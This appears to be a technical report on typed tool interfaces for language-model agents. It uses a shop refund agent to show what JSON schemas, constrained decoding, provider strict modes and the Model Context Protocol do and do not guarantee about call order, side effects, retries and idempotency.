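# Typed tool interfaces for language-model agents, and what they leave open about action order and side effects

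## What a typed tool call is

A language-model agent is a large language model joined to software that can act on what the model writes. The model produces only text, so to look up an order or delete a file, it writes a request for a named operation. Other software carries out the operation and returns the result as more text. Such an operation is called a *tool*. The model receives only the tool's name, a prose description and a schema, which formally describes the fields and values the tool takes. A *tool call* is one request to run a tool with particular arguments. The call is typed because a program can check its arguments against the schema before anything runs.

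OpenAI and Anthropic offer programmers typed tool calls. So does the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. These interfaces define the format of a single call but specify much less about the order of calls or their side effects.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle of tool use for programmers. An application sends the model the user's message and a list of tool definitions. The model replies with ordinary text or with a call, which contains a tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for named fields and their values. The application reads the call, runs the matching code and sends the model a new request containing the earlier messages, the call and its result. The model uses this longer text, called its context, to write the next call or a final answer. The cycle repeats until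 a reply contains no calls. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same procedure in five steps, and its examples of what a tool might do include issuing refunds for lost orders.

"The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes. The model proposes and other software executes, so the application has a chance to refuse a call before it takes effect. (A few tools are exceptions. Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, and the application usually sees them only after the fact.)

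This arrangement also limits the information available to the model. Anthropic's model Claude never receives a tool's code, only the schema and the results. If a refund tool pays out again each time it runs, nothing in the model's context shows this in advance unless a programmer wrote it into the description. A model can also make several calls in one reply, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. If a model puts a refund and the email announcing it in the same reply, it writes the email before the refund has any result.

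### From free text to typed calls

Early agents wrote their actions as free text. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave a model a few worked examples in which thoughts, actions and observations alternate. The actions were short strings such as `search[entity]` and `finish[answer]`, and a simple interface to Wikipedia supplied the observations. Programmers who build agents this way must extract each action from the model's text, often with a hand-written text pattern. Anthropic now treats such a pattern as a sign that the decision should have been a tool call.

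OpenAI announced typed tool calls on 13 June 2023 in *Function calling and other API updates*. Developers describe functions in JSON Schema, a language for describing JSON data, and models trained for this return a JSON object of arguments. The programmer Simon Willison's note on the announcement, *OpenAI*, called the feature effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. The new part was the form of the action. The announcement also advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before an agent sends an email, posts online or buys something, and did not present the typed form as a safeguard against bad actions.

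With function calling, developers still had to write a separate connector for each outside system. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) offered a common standard to replace them.

With function calling alone, the provider runs the model and returns its calls, and the developer's application executes them. MCP divides the application's side into a host, clients and servers. The *host* is the application that uses the model, such as a desktop assistant. A *server* is a program that offers tools, and a *client* is the host's connector to one server. The client requests the server's list of tools, the model picks one, and the client forwards the call to the server.

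Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) leaves consent and security policy to the host, which also keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the information it needs. If a shop keeps its order tools on one server and its email tool on another, the email server receives an address, a subject and a body, but nothing that shows whether a refund was issued first.

The protocol itself also does not link one call to the next. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* illustrates the usual workaround with a shopping basket. One tool creates the basket and returns an identifier, which the model must copy into every later call. The protocol does not distinguish this identifier from any other string.

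### A refund agent and its schema

For example, a shop might give an agent four tools for answering customers who want refunds. `find_user` takes an email address and returns a customer number. `get_order` takes an order number and returns the order's record. `refund_order` sends money back to the card used for the purchase, and `send_email` writes to the customer.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in much the same job. It simulates a shop with 1,000 orders and fifteen tools, seven of which change the database, and gives the agent a written policy to follow. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, takes its shop tasks from a later version of that benchmark.

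In MCP's format, the full definition of `refund_order` could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order to the card that paid for it.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^W[0-9]{7}$"
      },
      "amount_cents": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
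        "maximum": 50000
      },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "wrong_item", "not_delivered", "changed_mind"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `type` lines specify what kind of value each field takes. `pattern` restricts order numbers to a W and seven digits. `minimum` and `maximum` are inclusive bounds, so one call can refund anything from one cent to 500 dollars. `enum` lists the only reasons the shop accepts. Every field named under `required` must appear, and the last line forbids any others.

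A *validator* is a program that compares a call's arguments with these rules. It rejects an amount of "42 dollars" because that is a string, an amount of 60000 because that exceeds the maximum, and any call that gives no reason. Each rule applies separately. Because `minimum` constrains only numbers, the string "42 dollars" would pass without the `type` line. A call that satisfies every rule is *schema-valid*.

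*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, forbids validation rules from accepting or rejecting an input on any grounds besides the schema and the input itself. Checks against outside data are possible but are not part of the standard. Even JSON Schema's optional check for email addresses covers only how the address is written, and should not be expected to establish that the mailbox exists. The draft is not yet meant for use, and MCP assumes the version published in 2020 by default, but the JSON Schema project (2026) describes the draft as "little more than an edit" of that version.

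A schema validator will accept order number W1047734 when the customer's order is W1047733, even if W1047734 belongs to another customer or doesn't exist. Some providers also constrain the model's output during generation so that its calls fit the schema, but this doesn't prevent the error, because the wrong order number fits the schema too.

### One correct trace

Lena Marsh writes to the shop from lena@example.com. Order W1047733 contained two lamps, one arrived broken, and she wants a refund for it. Under the shop's policy, the agent may refund an order only to the customer who placed it, only after delivery, and only up to the price of the damaged goods. It must email the customer once the refund has gone through.

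The ordered record of an agent's calls and their results in one task is a *trace*. A correct one for Lena's request has four steps:

| Step | Call | Result | Change outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_user(email="lena@example.com")` | Customer u_381 | None |
| 2 | `get_order(order_id="W1047733")` | Customer u_381; delivered; two lamps at 4,200 cents each; nothing refunded | None |
| 3 | `refund_order(order_id="W1047733", amount_cents=4200, reason="damaged")` | Refund r_90 succeeded | 42 dollars go back to Lena's card |
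| 4 | `send_email(to="lena@example.com", subject="Your refund", body="We have refunded 42 dollars for the broken lamp.")` | Sent | Lena gets a message |

### Three questions about a call

Typing settles only whether the call in step 3 is well formed. It leaves open whether the call is the right one at that point and what it changes. The rest of this report covers those two questions.

Suppose the agent skips steps 1 and 2 and starts with the refund. The call is identical, so the validator passes it again. But the agent has now issued a refund for an order it never looked up, to someone who may not have placed it. The payment might still be correct, since Lena was telling the truth.

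Yao and colleagues score agents in their simulated shop by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the expected one. They acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it violated the policy by issuing a return without the customer's confirmation, because the final database does not show whether each call came at the right point.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, divide failed calls in a similar way. Some break the schema, some are schema-valid but cannot run, for instance because a file does not exist, and the rest are schema-valid but unproductive or wrong for the task. The last group is the most worrying in a shop, because a refund of 84 dollars for one lamp produces a success message, while a refund on a nonexistent order produces an error that lets the agent correct itself. Sigdel and Baral worked with tools for diagnosing faulty software,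 most of which only read files and logs, so a misguided call mainly wasted one of the agent's limited steps, whereas a misguided call to `refund_order` costs money.

### Side effects, preconditions and repeated calls

A *side effect* is a change that a call makes outside the agent. Steps 3 and 4 have side effects, and steps 1 and 2 only read. The schemas do not mark this difference. `get_order` and `send_email` both take strings, and a validator checks them the same way.

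A *precondition* is a fact that must hold before a call may run. It can concern earlier calls (`get_order` has returned this order) or the state of the world (nobody has refunded the broken lamp yet). The state of the world can change while the agent works. If a human colleague refunds the lamp between steps 2 and 3, step 3 becomes a mistake, even though the agent's trace up to that point is still correct.

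Tool developers can enforce some preconditions in code. In τ-bench, for example, a call produces an error if the payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the written policy, and the agent has to follow them without the code checking them. The shop's programmers can likewise choose whether to enforce each of their rules in code, and the schema of `refund_order` could stay the same either way.

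An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it with the same arguments changes nothing more. Reading an order is idempotent, but `refund_order`, as the shop has built it, is not, because a second call issues a second refund. Lena paid for two lamps, so a second refund of 4,200 cents would go through even if the server capped refunds at the order's total. The programmers could instead have written the tool to set the total refunded on an order to the given amount. Running that version twice would refund Lena 42 dollars in total. Both versions could use exactly the same schema.

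The difference matters most when a reply goes missing. If the agent sends step 3 and the connection times out, the request may never have reached the shop's server, or the server may have paid and its reply been lost. The agent then has an *unknown outcome*, meaning it cannot tell whether the call took effect. If it repeats the call, Lena may receive 84 dollars, but if it goes on to step 4, it may announce a refund that never happened. The validator cannot help, because the arguments were valid the first time and would be valid again.

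## How function-calling APIs enforce a schema

At a minimum, a function-calling API includes the schema in the model's prompt. A validator can also check the finished call and make the model retry if the call is invalid. The strictest method, *constrained decoding*, limits what the model can write while it generates the call.

### Prompting, checking and constraining

OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the model's instructions, in a syntax the model was trained on. Without further enforcement, the model follows the schema on what OpenAI calls a "best effort" basis, and the results vary by model. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had four open-weight models turn 300 restaurant orders into JSON. With the schema only in the prompt, two models produced valid output every time, while the small Llama-3.1-8B did so in 68.7 percent of cases.

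A validator can catch the remaining errors. If a call fails the check, the application returns the error to the model, which writes the call again. Each retry requires another generation, and the model may repeat its mistake, but retrying is safe because a rejected call never runs. If the model writes "42 dollars" three times before it writes 4200, Lena still gets one refund. Repeating a call after a timeout may not be safe, because the first call may already have run.

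Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model generates its output. A model writes in *tokens*, pieces of text that range from a single character to a word or more. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one. Before each pick, constrained decoding removes the tokens that cannot lead to output that fits the schema.

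OpenAI added constrained decoding to its API in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), training alone brought a new model to 93 percent on the company's benchmark of complex schemas, and constrained decoding brought it to 100 percent. Willison pointed out at the time that open-source tools already guaranteed schema-conforming output for models with downloadable weights. Anthropic later announced a public beta for two of its models in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*.

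### A refund amount, token by token

The software first compiles the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. For `refund_order`, leaving out spaces, the grammar could look like this:

```text
call    →  {"order_id": order ,"amount_cents": amount ,"reason": reason }
order   →  "W D D D D D D D"
amount  →  N | N D | N D D | N D D D | F D D D D | 50000
reason  →  "damaged" | "wrong_item" | "not_delivered" | "changed_mind"
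```

D stands for any digit, N for a digit from 1 to 9, and F for a digit from 1 to 4. The bars separate alternatives. The `amount` rule matches exactly the whole numbers from 1 to 50000.

During generation, the software tracks which part of the grammar the output has reached. Suppose the model has written everything up to `"amount_cents":`, and its vocabulary has a token for each string of one to three digits. It gives the token `420` a probability of 0.60 and `840` a probability of 0.15. It also gives 0.20 to a quotation mark, which would begin a string such as "42 dollars", and 0.05 to a minus sign. The grammar allows neither of these, so the software *masks* them, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero. It then rescales the rest. If V is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token t is

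p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in V.

Here `420` gets 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 and `840` gets 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. The software samples from these two and repeats the procedure for the next token:

| Amount so far | Allowed next | Blocked | Token picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | One to three digits, not starting with 0 | Quotation mark, minus sign, letters | `420` |
| 420 | A comma, or one or two digits | Three digits, letters, closing brace | `0` |
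| 4200 | A comma, or one digit | Two or three digits, letters, closing brace | `,` |

The mask still blocks the closing brace because `reason` is missing. After 4200 it allows a fifth digit, since 42000 is below the maximum, but after 8400 it would allow only the comma, since 84000 is above it. The mask does not affect the choice between 4200 (one lamp) and 8400 (two lamps). The correct amount is four times as likely as the other both before and after masking.

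This schema is flat, so a program with a fixed number of states could track it. OpenAI uses context-free grammars, which are more powerful, because some schemas are recursive. A web page element, for example, may contain other elements to any depth, and a program with a fixed number of states can't in general match all the brackets.

### What strict modes guarantee

OpenAI and Anthropic both switch constrained decoding on with the setting `strict: true` in a tool's definition. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* promises that a call's arguments match the schema and that its tool name is one of those on offer. Both companies support only part of JSON Schema, however, and not the same part. For the rules in `refund_order`, the lists in OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* compare as follows:

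| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | Supported | Supported |
| `pattern` | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | Supported if simple |
| `minimum`, `maximum` | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | Not supported |
| `enum` | Supported | Supported, but capital letters may differ |
| `required` | Must list every field | May leave up to 24 fields optional per request |
| `additionalProperties: false` | Mandatory | Mandatory |

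With this schema, a strict call on OpenAI's API cannot contain an amount of 60000 cents. Anthropic's API would reject the schema with an error, so the shop would have to delete both bounds before turning strict mode on, and then check the amount in its own code. For structured replies, most helpers in Anthropic's programming libraries automatically remove the unsupported bounds, copy them into the field's description, and in some cases check the finished reply against the original schema. One of Anthropic's examples limits the number of airline passengers with an `enum` of the numbers from 1 to 10, but listing 50,000 possible amounts this way would be impractical.

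Developers can also end up without strict mode by accident. If they omit the setting in OpenAI's Responses API, the API tries to make the schema strict and falls back to best effort when it can't. The only sign of the fallback is `strict: false` in the response. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface is non-strict by default.

In the Gemini API, schema enforcement depends on the request's mode. According to Google's guide *Function calling with the Gemini API*, the modes `ANY` and `VALIDATED` ensure that calls follow the schema. Google does not promise this for `AUTO`, the default for requests with only developer-defined functions. Google also makes the weaker claim that `VALIDATED` "reduces" malformed calls, and the guide's version for the Interactions API labelled the mode a preview in May 2026. Both versions of the guide limit schemas to a subset of OpenAPI, a related format. Google's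 *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for `minimum` and `maximum` in structured replies, but the function-calling guide does not list them among the parts of a tool definition.

Some other providers guarantee less. Cohere's *Structured Outputs support for tool use* covers tool names, parameter names, types and required parameters. Databricks' *Structured outputs*, which describes a platform for hosted models, excludes limits on length and size. A list of keywords doesn't show how reliably the software enforces each one. JSONSchemaBench, a 2025 benchmark that Li cites, measures this by testing constrained-decoding software against JSON Schema test suites.

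### Refusals, cut-off calls and forced values

The guarantee covers only calls that the model finishes. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks it with a stop reason but still sends status code 200, which normally means success, so an application that checks only for error codes will miss the refusal.

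A reply can also hit its token limit partway through a value, for example after `"amount_cents":42` when the full amount was 4200. Some programs repair broken JSON by closing the open brackets, which here would produce a refund of 42 cents. A validator would still reject the repaired call because it has no `reason`, but the call would pass if the schema listed the amount last. OpenAI's content filter can interrupt output in the same way, and Google tells developers to always check why generation stopped.

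Constrained decoding can lead to truncation. Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who explained in 2024 that a confused model may print valid output forever without closing the object. The mask only blocks invalid tokens, so it can't make the model stop writing a string with no maximum length, such as the body of an email, where another letter is always valid.

Enforcing the schema can also hide missing information. If Lena never gave an order number, an unconstrained model might write "unknown", and the validator would reject it. Under the mask, a model that has started a `refund_order` call can write only a W and seven digits, so it has to make up a number. OpenAI warns that models may hallucinate values when the input doesn't fit the schema, and suggests instructing them to return empty parameters instead. The shop would then need a schema that allows an empty order number and code that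 refuses to issue a refund without one. More generally, validity is a poor guide to correctness. The best model in Li's tests got 81.3 percent of orders right in strict mode, although all its output was valid.

### The few controls that affect order

Strict mode does not determine which tool the model calls, or whether it calls one. mistral.rs' *Strict tool calling*, a guide to open-source software for running models, leaves that to a separate setting called `tool_choice`. OpenAI's and Google's function-calling guides offer similar controls, as do Anthropic's *Define tools* and Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*:

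| Effect on the next reply | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides whether to call a tool | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` |
| Model must call some tool | `required` | `any` | `ANY` |
| Model must call one particular tool | Name the function | `tool` | `ANY` with one allowed name |
| Model may not call tools | `none` | `none` | `NONE` |
| Model may use only some tools | `allowed_tools` | Send only those tools | `allowed_function_names` |
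| Model makes at most one call | `parallel_tool_calls: false` | `disable_parallel_tool_use: true` | No switch in the guide |

Each setting applies to a single request, and none can express a condition such as "`refund_order` only after `get_order`". But the host can change the settings between requests. With parallel calls off, the shop's host could take the agent through four stages:

```text
1. Allow find_user.     Continue when it returns a customer number.
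2. Allow get_order.     Continue when the order belongs to that customer,
                        has been delivered and has no refund yet.
3. Allow refund_order.  Continue when it reports success.
4. Allow send_email.    Stop when it reports success.
```

The agent can no longer start with the refund. It could still name another customer's order in stage 3, so the host must also compare the order number with the one from stage 2. OpenAI recommends avoiding this problem by not asking the model for arguments the code already knows. In its example, the `submit_refund()` function has no parameters, and the application supplies the order number.

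The host must also decide at each stage whether a call is required or optional. If it requires `find_user` before Lena has given her email address, the model has to invent one. Making the call optional lets the model ask her for the address.

This procedure exists only in the host's code. The provider applies whatever settings arrive with a request and would also accept settings that allow `refund_order` first. If the shop later gives the same four tools to a second application, it can reuse the schemas, but its programmers have to write the stages again. They also have to foresee every legitimate path, such as refunding two orders for one customer or only telling a customer where a parcel is. The more of these paths the host fixes in advance, the less the agent can adapt to what customers ask for.

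Providers store the processed form of earlier messages so that they don't have to compute it again. Changing `tool_choice` on Anthropic's API also has the smaller drawback of discarding this stored form. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting lets the host vary the permitted tools without changing the full list or losing the stored form.

OpenAI also suggests combining functions that always run in sequence, which fixes their order. The shop could merge `refund_order` and `send_email` into one tool that sends the email only after a successful refund. The tool's code would then enforce that order in every application that uses the tool. Some researchers have instead extended constrained decoding to rules about which call may come next.

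### What the providers leave to developers

Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, leaves execution to the developer. The host can check permissions before running a call, and Google advises validating calls with the user if they have significant consequences, such as placing an order. But Google's Python library can also run functions automatically, returning each result to the model without passing through the host's own loop. A developer who uses this feature has to put the confirmation inside the function or switch automatic execution off.

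The developer also decides how to handle retries after a tool fails. Anthropic's promise that strict mode removes the need "to validate and retry tool calls" concerns calls with malformed arguments. If `refund_order` times out, the shop's code has to report the timeout to the model as a result. OpenAI leaves the format of results open, so the programmers could return "failed" or "outcome unknown, check the order first". Returning "failed" could lead the model to issue a second refund.

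The order of parallel calls isn't fixed either. Google intends them for functions that don't depend on each other, but the model selects which calls go in one reply. Google's API matches each result to its call by an identifier, so the host can run the calls at the same time and return the results in any order. If the model puts the calls for Lena's refund and her email in one reply, the email may go out first. A host that runs the calls in the order listed would attempt the refund first, but if the payment failed, it would still send the email announcing the refund unless its code stops at the first error.

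## What the Model Context Protocol requires and what it leaves open

MCP does not require a lookup before a refund or ensure that a repeated refund pays only once. It does have some features that help a server's programmers enforce these rules themselves.

The current version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version. In the specification, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option.

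### A refund as an MCP exchange

The client gets the server's tool definitions with a `tools/list` request. When the model asks for Lena's refund, the client sends this message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "W1047733",
      "amount_cents": 4200,
      "reason": "damaged"
    }
  }
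}
```

A real request also carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The server pays the refund and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "{\"refund_id\": \"r_90\", \"status\": \"succeeded\"}"
      }
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "refund_id": "r_90",
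      "status": "succeeded"
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The `id` matches the reply to its request. `structuredContent` holds the result as data, and `content` repeats it as text for older clients.

A server can publish an *output schema* for a tool's results as well as the input schema for its arguments. The tool's structured results must then fit the output schema, and clients should check that they do. The shop's output schema could require a `status` of `succeeded`, `failed` or `unknown`, which would give its server a fixed way to report that a payment's outcome is unknown.

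Since July, both schemas may use any keyword from the 2020 version of JSON Schema, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. For example, the shop could now require a photo number whenever the reason is `damaged`. Such a condition can link two fields of one call, but it still can't refer to an earlier call. A schema that MCP permits may fail in a provider's strict mode.

### Duties and gaps

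Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page assigns most of the firm duties to servers and most of the recommendations to clients:

| Matter | Strength of the rule |
|---|---|
| The server validates inputs, controls access and limits how often tools run | MUST |
| The server's structured results fit the output schema, if there is one | MUST |
| A person can deny tool calls | SHOULD |
| The client asks the user to confirm sensitive operations and shows the inputs first | SHOULD |
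| The client sets timeouts and logs tool use | SHOULD |
| One tool runs only after another | No rule |
| A repeated call takes effect only once | No rule |
| A later call can undo an earlier one | No rule |

The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't prescribe how an application should involve that person. A `tools/call` request also has no field for an approval, so the shop's server can't determine from the refund request whether an employee checked the amount or the host ran the call automatically.

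The US National Security Agency warns in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that once a user has approved a server, the server's capabilities or data access can often change without a new approval. The agency also quotes the protocol's own documentation, which states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

### Errors and unknown outcomes

MCP has two kinds of error. A server returns a *protocol error* when a request is faulty, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. It returns a *tool execution error*, a result with `isError: true`, for out-of-range inputs, broken business rules and failures of outside services. Clients should pass execution errors to the model so it can correct itself. They may also pass on protocol errors, but models are less likely to be able to fix those.

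Neither kind of error has a field that shows whether the call changed anything. If the agent asks for 60000 cents, the server rejects the amount before paying, and the model can safely try a smaller one. But if the server forwards a correct refund to the card company and gets no answer, Lena may already have her money. The model receives this error in the same form because it is also a failure of an outside service. The specification describes such errors as feedback that helps models "retry with adjusted parameters." The shop's programmers can explain in the error text that the refund may have gone through, but a host that works with many servers can't count on all of them to do so.

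A reply can also be lost between the server and the client. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) assigns no error code to a timeout in the client's own software. It specifies only that developers should keep such local errors distinguishable from errors sent by the server. The distinction is useful because an error from the server shows that the request arrived, while a local timeout does not. The host's developers decide what the model reads after a timeout.

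### Repeating a lost request

Before July, a client that lost its HTTP connection could reconnect and, if the server supported it, receive the messages it had missed. The new version removes this feature. If the stream carrying a response breaks, the request is lost, and clients "MUST re-issue it as a new request with a new request ID," according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes.

The list makes no exception for tools with side effects. Read literally, the rule requires the client to resend Lena's refund request even if the server paid the refund before the connection broke. The rule may be meant only to specify the form of a retry if the client makes one. If the client does retry, the server receives two requests for 4,200 cents that differ only in their `id`. It would receive the same two requests if the agent meant to refund both lamps separately.

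The NSA guidance notes that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP" and that developers may overlook it. The guidance covers the November 2025 version, but the July version added no rule enforcing idempotency. JSON-RPC, the message format MCP builds on, has no such rule either.

The agency recommends adding expiry times and replay protection to messages so that a server can recognize delayed or duplicated ones. This works against exact copies, but a client's own retry is a new message with a new `id`. The server therefore also needs something that stays the same across attempts, such as an *idempotency key*, which is an identifier sent with a write so that the service executes the write at most once.

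Prerit Munjal's slides for an MCP developer conference in India show a refund tool with such a key. The caller creates the key before the first attempt and reuses it on every retry. The server saves the key and the refund in one transaction, and if the key arrives again, it returns the saved result without paying again. In MCP the key would be an ordinary argument. If the shop lets the model create the key and the model creates a new one for the second attempt, Lena still gets 84 dollars. The host's code can avoid this by creating the key itself.

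### What the end of sessions means for order

In earlier versions of MCP, a connection began with a handshake, after which the server could keep a *session*, a memory tied to that client's connection. Developers made different assumptions about what a session covered. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, describes how two conversations could share state through the same server, so that instructions in one affected the other.

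*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed removing sessions, and the July version of the protocol removed them. Each request must now contain everything needed to process it, and servers must not infer context from earlier requests, even on the same connection. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), any copy of a server can now answer any request, so operators can add copies without shared session storage.

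The redesign also limits how a server can use its tool list to enforce order. The list may change over time and may depend on the credentials in the request, but it must not vary between connections or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. The shop's server therefore can't hide `refund_order` until the agent has called `get_order`. The host still can, because it chooses which of the listed tools to show the model.

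A server can still keep a database, so it can check any precondition about the state of the world, such as whether someone has already refunded the lamp. Preconditions about the agent's earlier calls are harder to check. The server may have recorded that somebody looked up W1047733 a minute ago, but nothing in a plain refund request connects it to that lookup.

MCP's answer is a *handle*, an identifier that one tool returns and a later call passes back, like the basket number in the specification's shopping example. The shop could use one to enforce the lookup:

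```text
get_order(order_id="W1047733")
    returns the order's record and review_id="rv_7c1e"

refund_order(order_id="W1047733", amount_cents=4200,
             reason="damaged", review_id="rv_7c1e")
    the server finds rv_7c1e in its database, checks that it
    belongs to this order and has not expired, and pays
```

If the agent starts with the refund, it has no `review_id`, and an invented one fails the server's check. The server now enforces the order of the two calls in every application that uses it. But the rule exists only in the server's code. Neither schema shows that `review_id` comes from `get_order`, so the model has to learn this from the descriptions.

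The specification requires an explicit identifier, or handle, for any state that spans several requests, but its guidance on designing handles isn't binding. The guidance advises servers that know who is calling to check the caller's permission each time, because a handle doesn't prove a right to use it. It also advises them to state in the tool's description how long a handle lasts, and to return an execution error when one has expired so that the model can create another. The maintainers report in the Model Context Protocol announcement that handles work better than hidden session state, since the model can see them and pass them between tools. However, the model can also lose them or mix them up.

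A handle doesn't make a refund idempotent. If the client sends the second call twice with the same `review_id`, the server pays twice unless its code marks the handle as used. If it does, the repeated call should return the first refund's result, because "already used" alone wouldn't show whether the payment had succeeded.

### Stopping a call to ask for confirmation

Sometimes a server needs an answer from the user before it can finish a call. It used to send the client a request of its own while the call was still running. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* replaces this with a pattern in which the server ends the first request and the client tries again. Suppose the shop wants Lena to confirm the amount:

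| Request | The client sends | The server returns | Money sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `id` 3 | `refund_order` for 4,200 cents | `input_required`, with the question "Refund 42 dollars to your card?" | None |
| `id` 4 | The same call, with Lena's answer | `complete`, with refund r_90 | 42 dollars |

Along with the question, the server can return `requestState`, a string that only the server needs to understand. The client sends it back unchanged with the answer, so the server can resume without storing anything. Because a client could tamper with the string, the Model Context Protocol requires servers to protect its integrity wherever it affects permissions or business rules. It also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request. Together, these measures prevent an agent from attaching Lena's approval of 42 dollars to a refund of 84.

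This moves the decision to ask from the host to the tool. Supabase, a database company quoted in the release announcement, says its MCP tools will be able to confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. But a server may ask only questions that the client has declared support for, and it must not assume that the client will return an answer. The client may gather answers "from the user or other sources," so a server that receives `accept` has to trust the host that a person chose it.

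Recovery is easy if the connection fails before Lena answers, because the server hasn't paid anything. If the reply to request 4 is lost, it is again unclear whether the server has paid. The recommended protections limit how long someone can reuse `requestState` and for which request, but according to the specification, they don't guarantee single use. A quick retry comes from the same user with the same arguments, so it passes all of these checks. Servers that must accept a given state at most once have to enforce that themselves.

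### Tasks

The Model Context Protocol has an optional extension, *Tasks*, for calls that take a long time. It lets a server respond to `tools/call` with a task identifier and continue the work in the background. The client then uses `tasks/get` to check whether the task is working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. The server must save the task before it sends the identifier, and clients should keep the identifier in persistent storage so that they can continue after a crash.

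This is the most useful part of the current design for recovery. If the shop handles refunds as tasks, an agent that has received the task identifier can still find out what happened to Lena's money after losing its connection and restarting. It can also repeat the status check safely. Chang and McCaffrey (2026), in *Tasks Extension*, explain that an earlier draft let clients submit answers through `tasks/get`, so a repeated status check could have submitted an answer twice. They moved answers to a separate method, `tasks/update`, and `tasks/get` now only reads.

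If the server's first reply is lost, the client cannot check on the task, because that reply contains the identifier the server generated. An experimental version of Tasks in the November 2025 specification had a `tasks/list` method that might have helped. Chang and McCaffrey removed it because, without sessions, many servers could not reliably tell which tasks belonged to which caller, and a list could have exposed one caller's tasks to another. A client that never received its identifier can only call `refund_order` again, which may start a second refund.

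The extension has other limits:

- The server alone decides whether a call becomes a task, and it may do so only if the client has declared support.
- A task can be `completed` and still contain a tool execution error, because `failed` is reserved for protocol errors. A host that reads only the status could take a declined refund for a successful one.
- A cancellation request obliges the server to acknowledge it, but not to stop the work. It doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone through.
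- A server may delete a task after its stated lifetime, so "task not found" doesn't show that the refund never happened.

Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, plan to develop Tasks further and move it into the specification itself.

### Four hints about side effects

MCP lets servers describe side effects in *annotations*, optional fields in a tool's definition. There are four for behaviour. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, lists their defaults and the ways a client might use them:

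| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may do more than add things | true | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments changes nothing more | false | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | true | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

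A tool without annotations therefore counts as one that may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside systems. Annotations improve on the schema by letting developers state otherwise. `get_order` could set `readOnlyHint` to true. The shop's current `refund_order` should leave `idempotentHint` at false, but the version that sets an order's total refunded amount could change it to true.

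The hints are coarse, however. `destructiveHint` distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones. Sending an email only adds a message, so the shop could accurately mark `send_email` as non-destructive, even though nobody can take the message back. Annotations also describe the whole tool rather than individual calls, so `refund_order` has the same hints whether it refunds one cent or 500 dollars.

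Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The *ToolAnnotationsSchema* documentation in the protocol's TypeScript library adds that clients should never decide how to use a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server. The protocol doesn't verify the name a server gives itself, so the name isn't a reason to trust the server. According to the March post, most applications in practice trust whatever the user has installed.

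### The dispute over hints

When developers first proposed annotations, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client would do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it.

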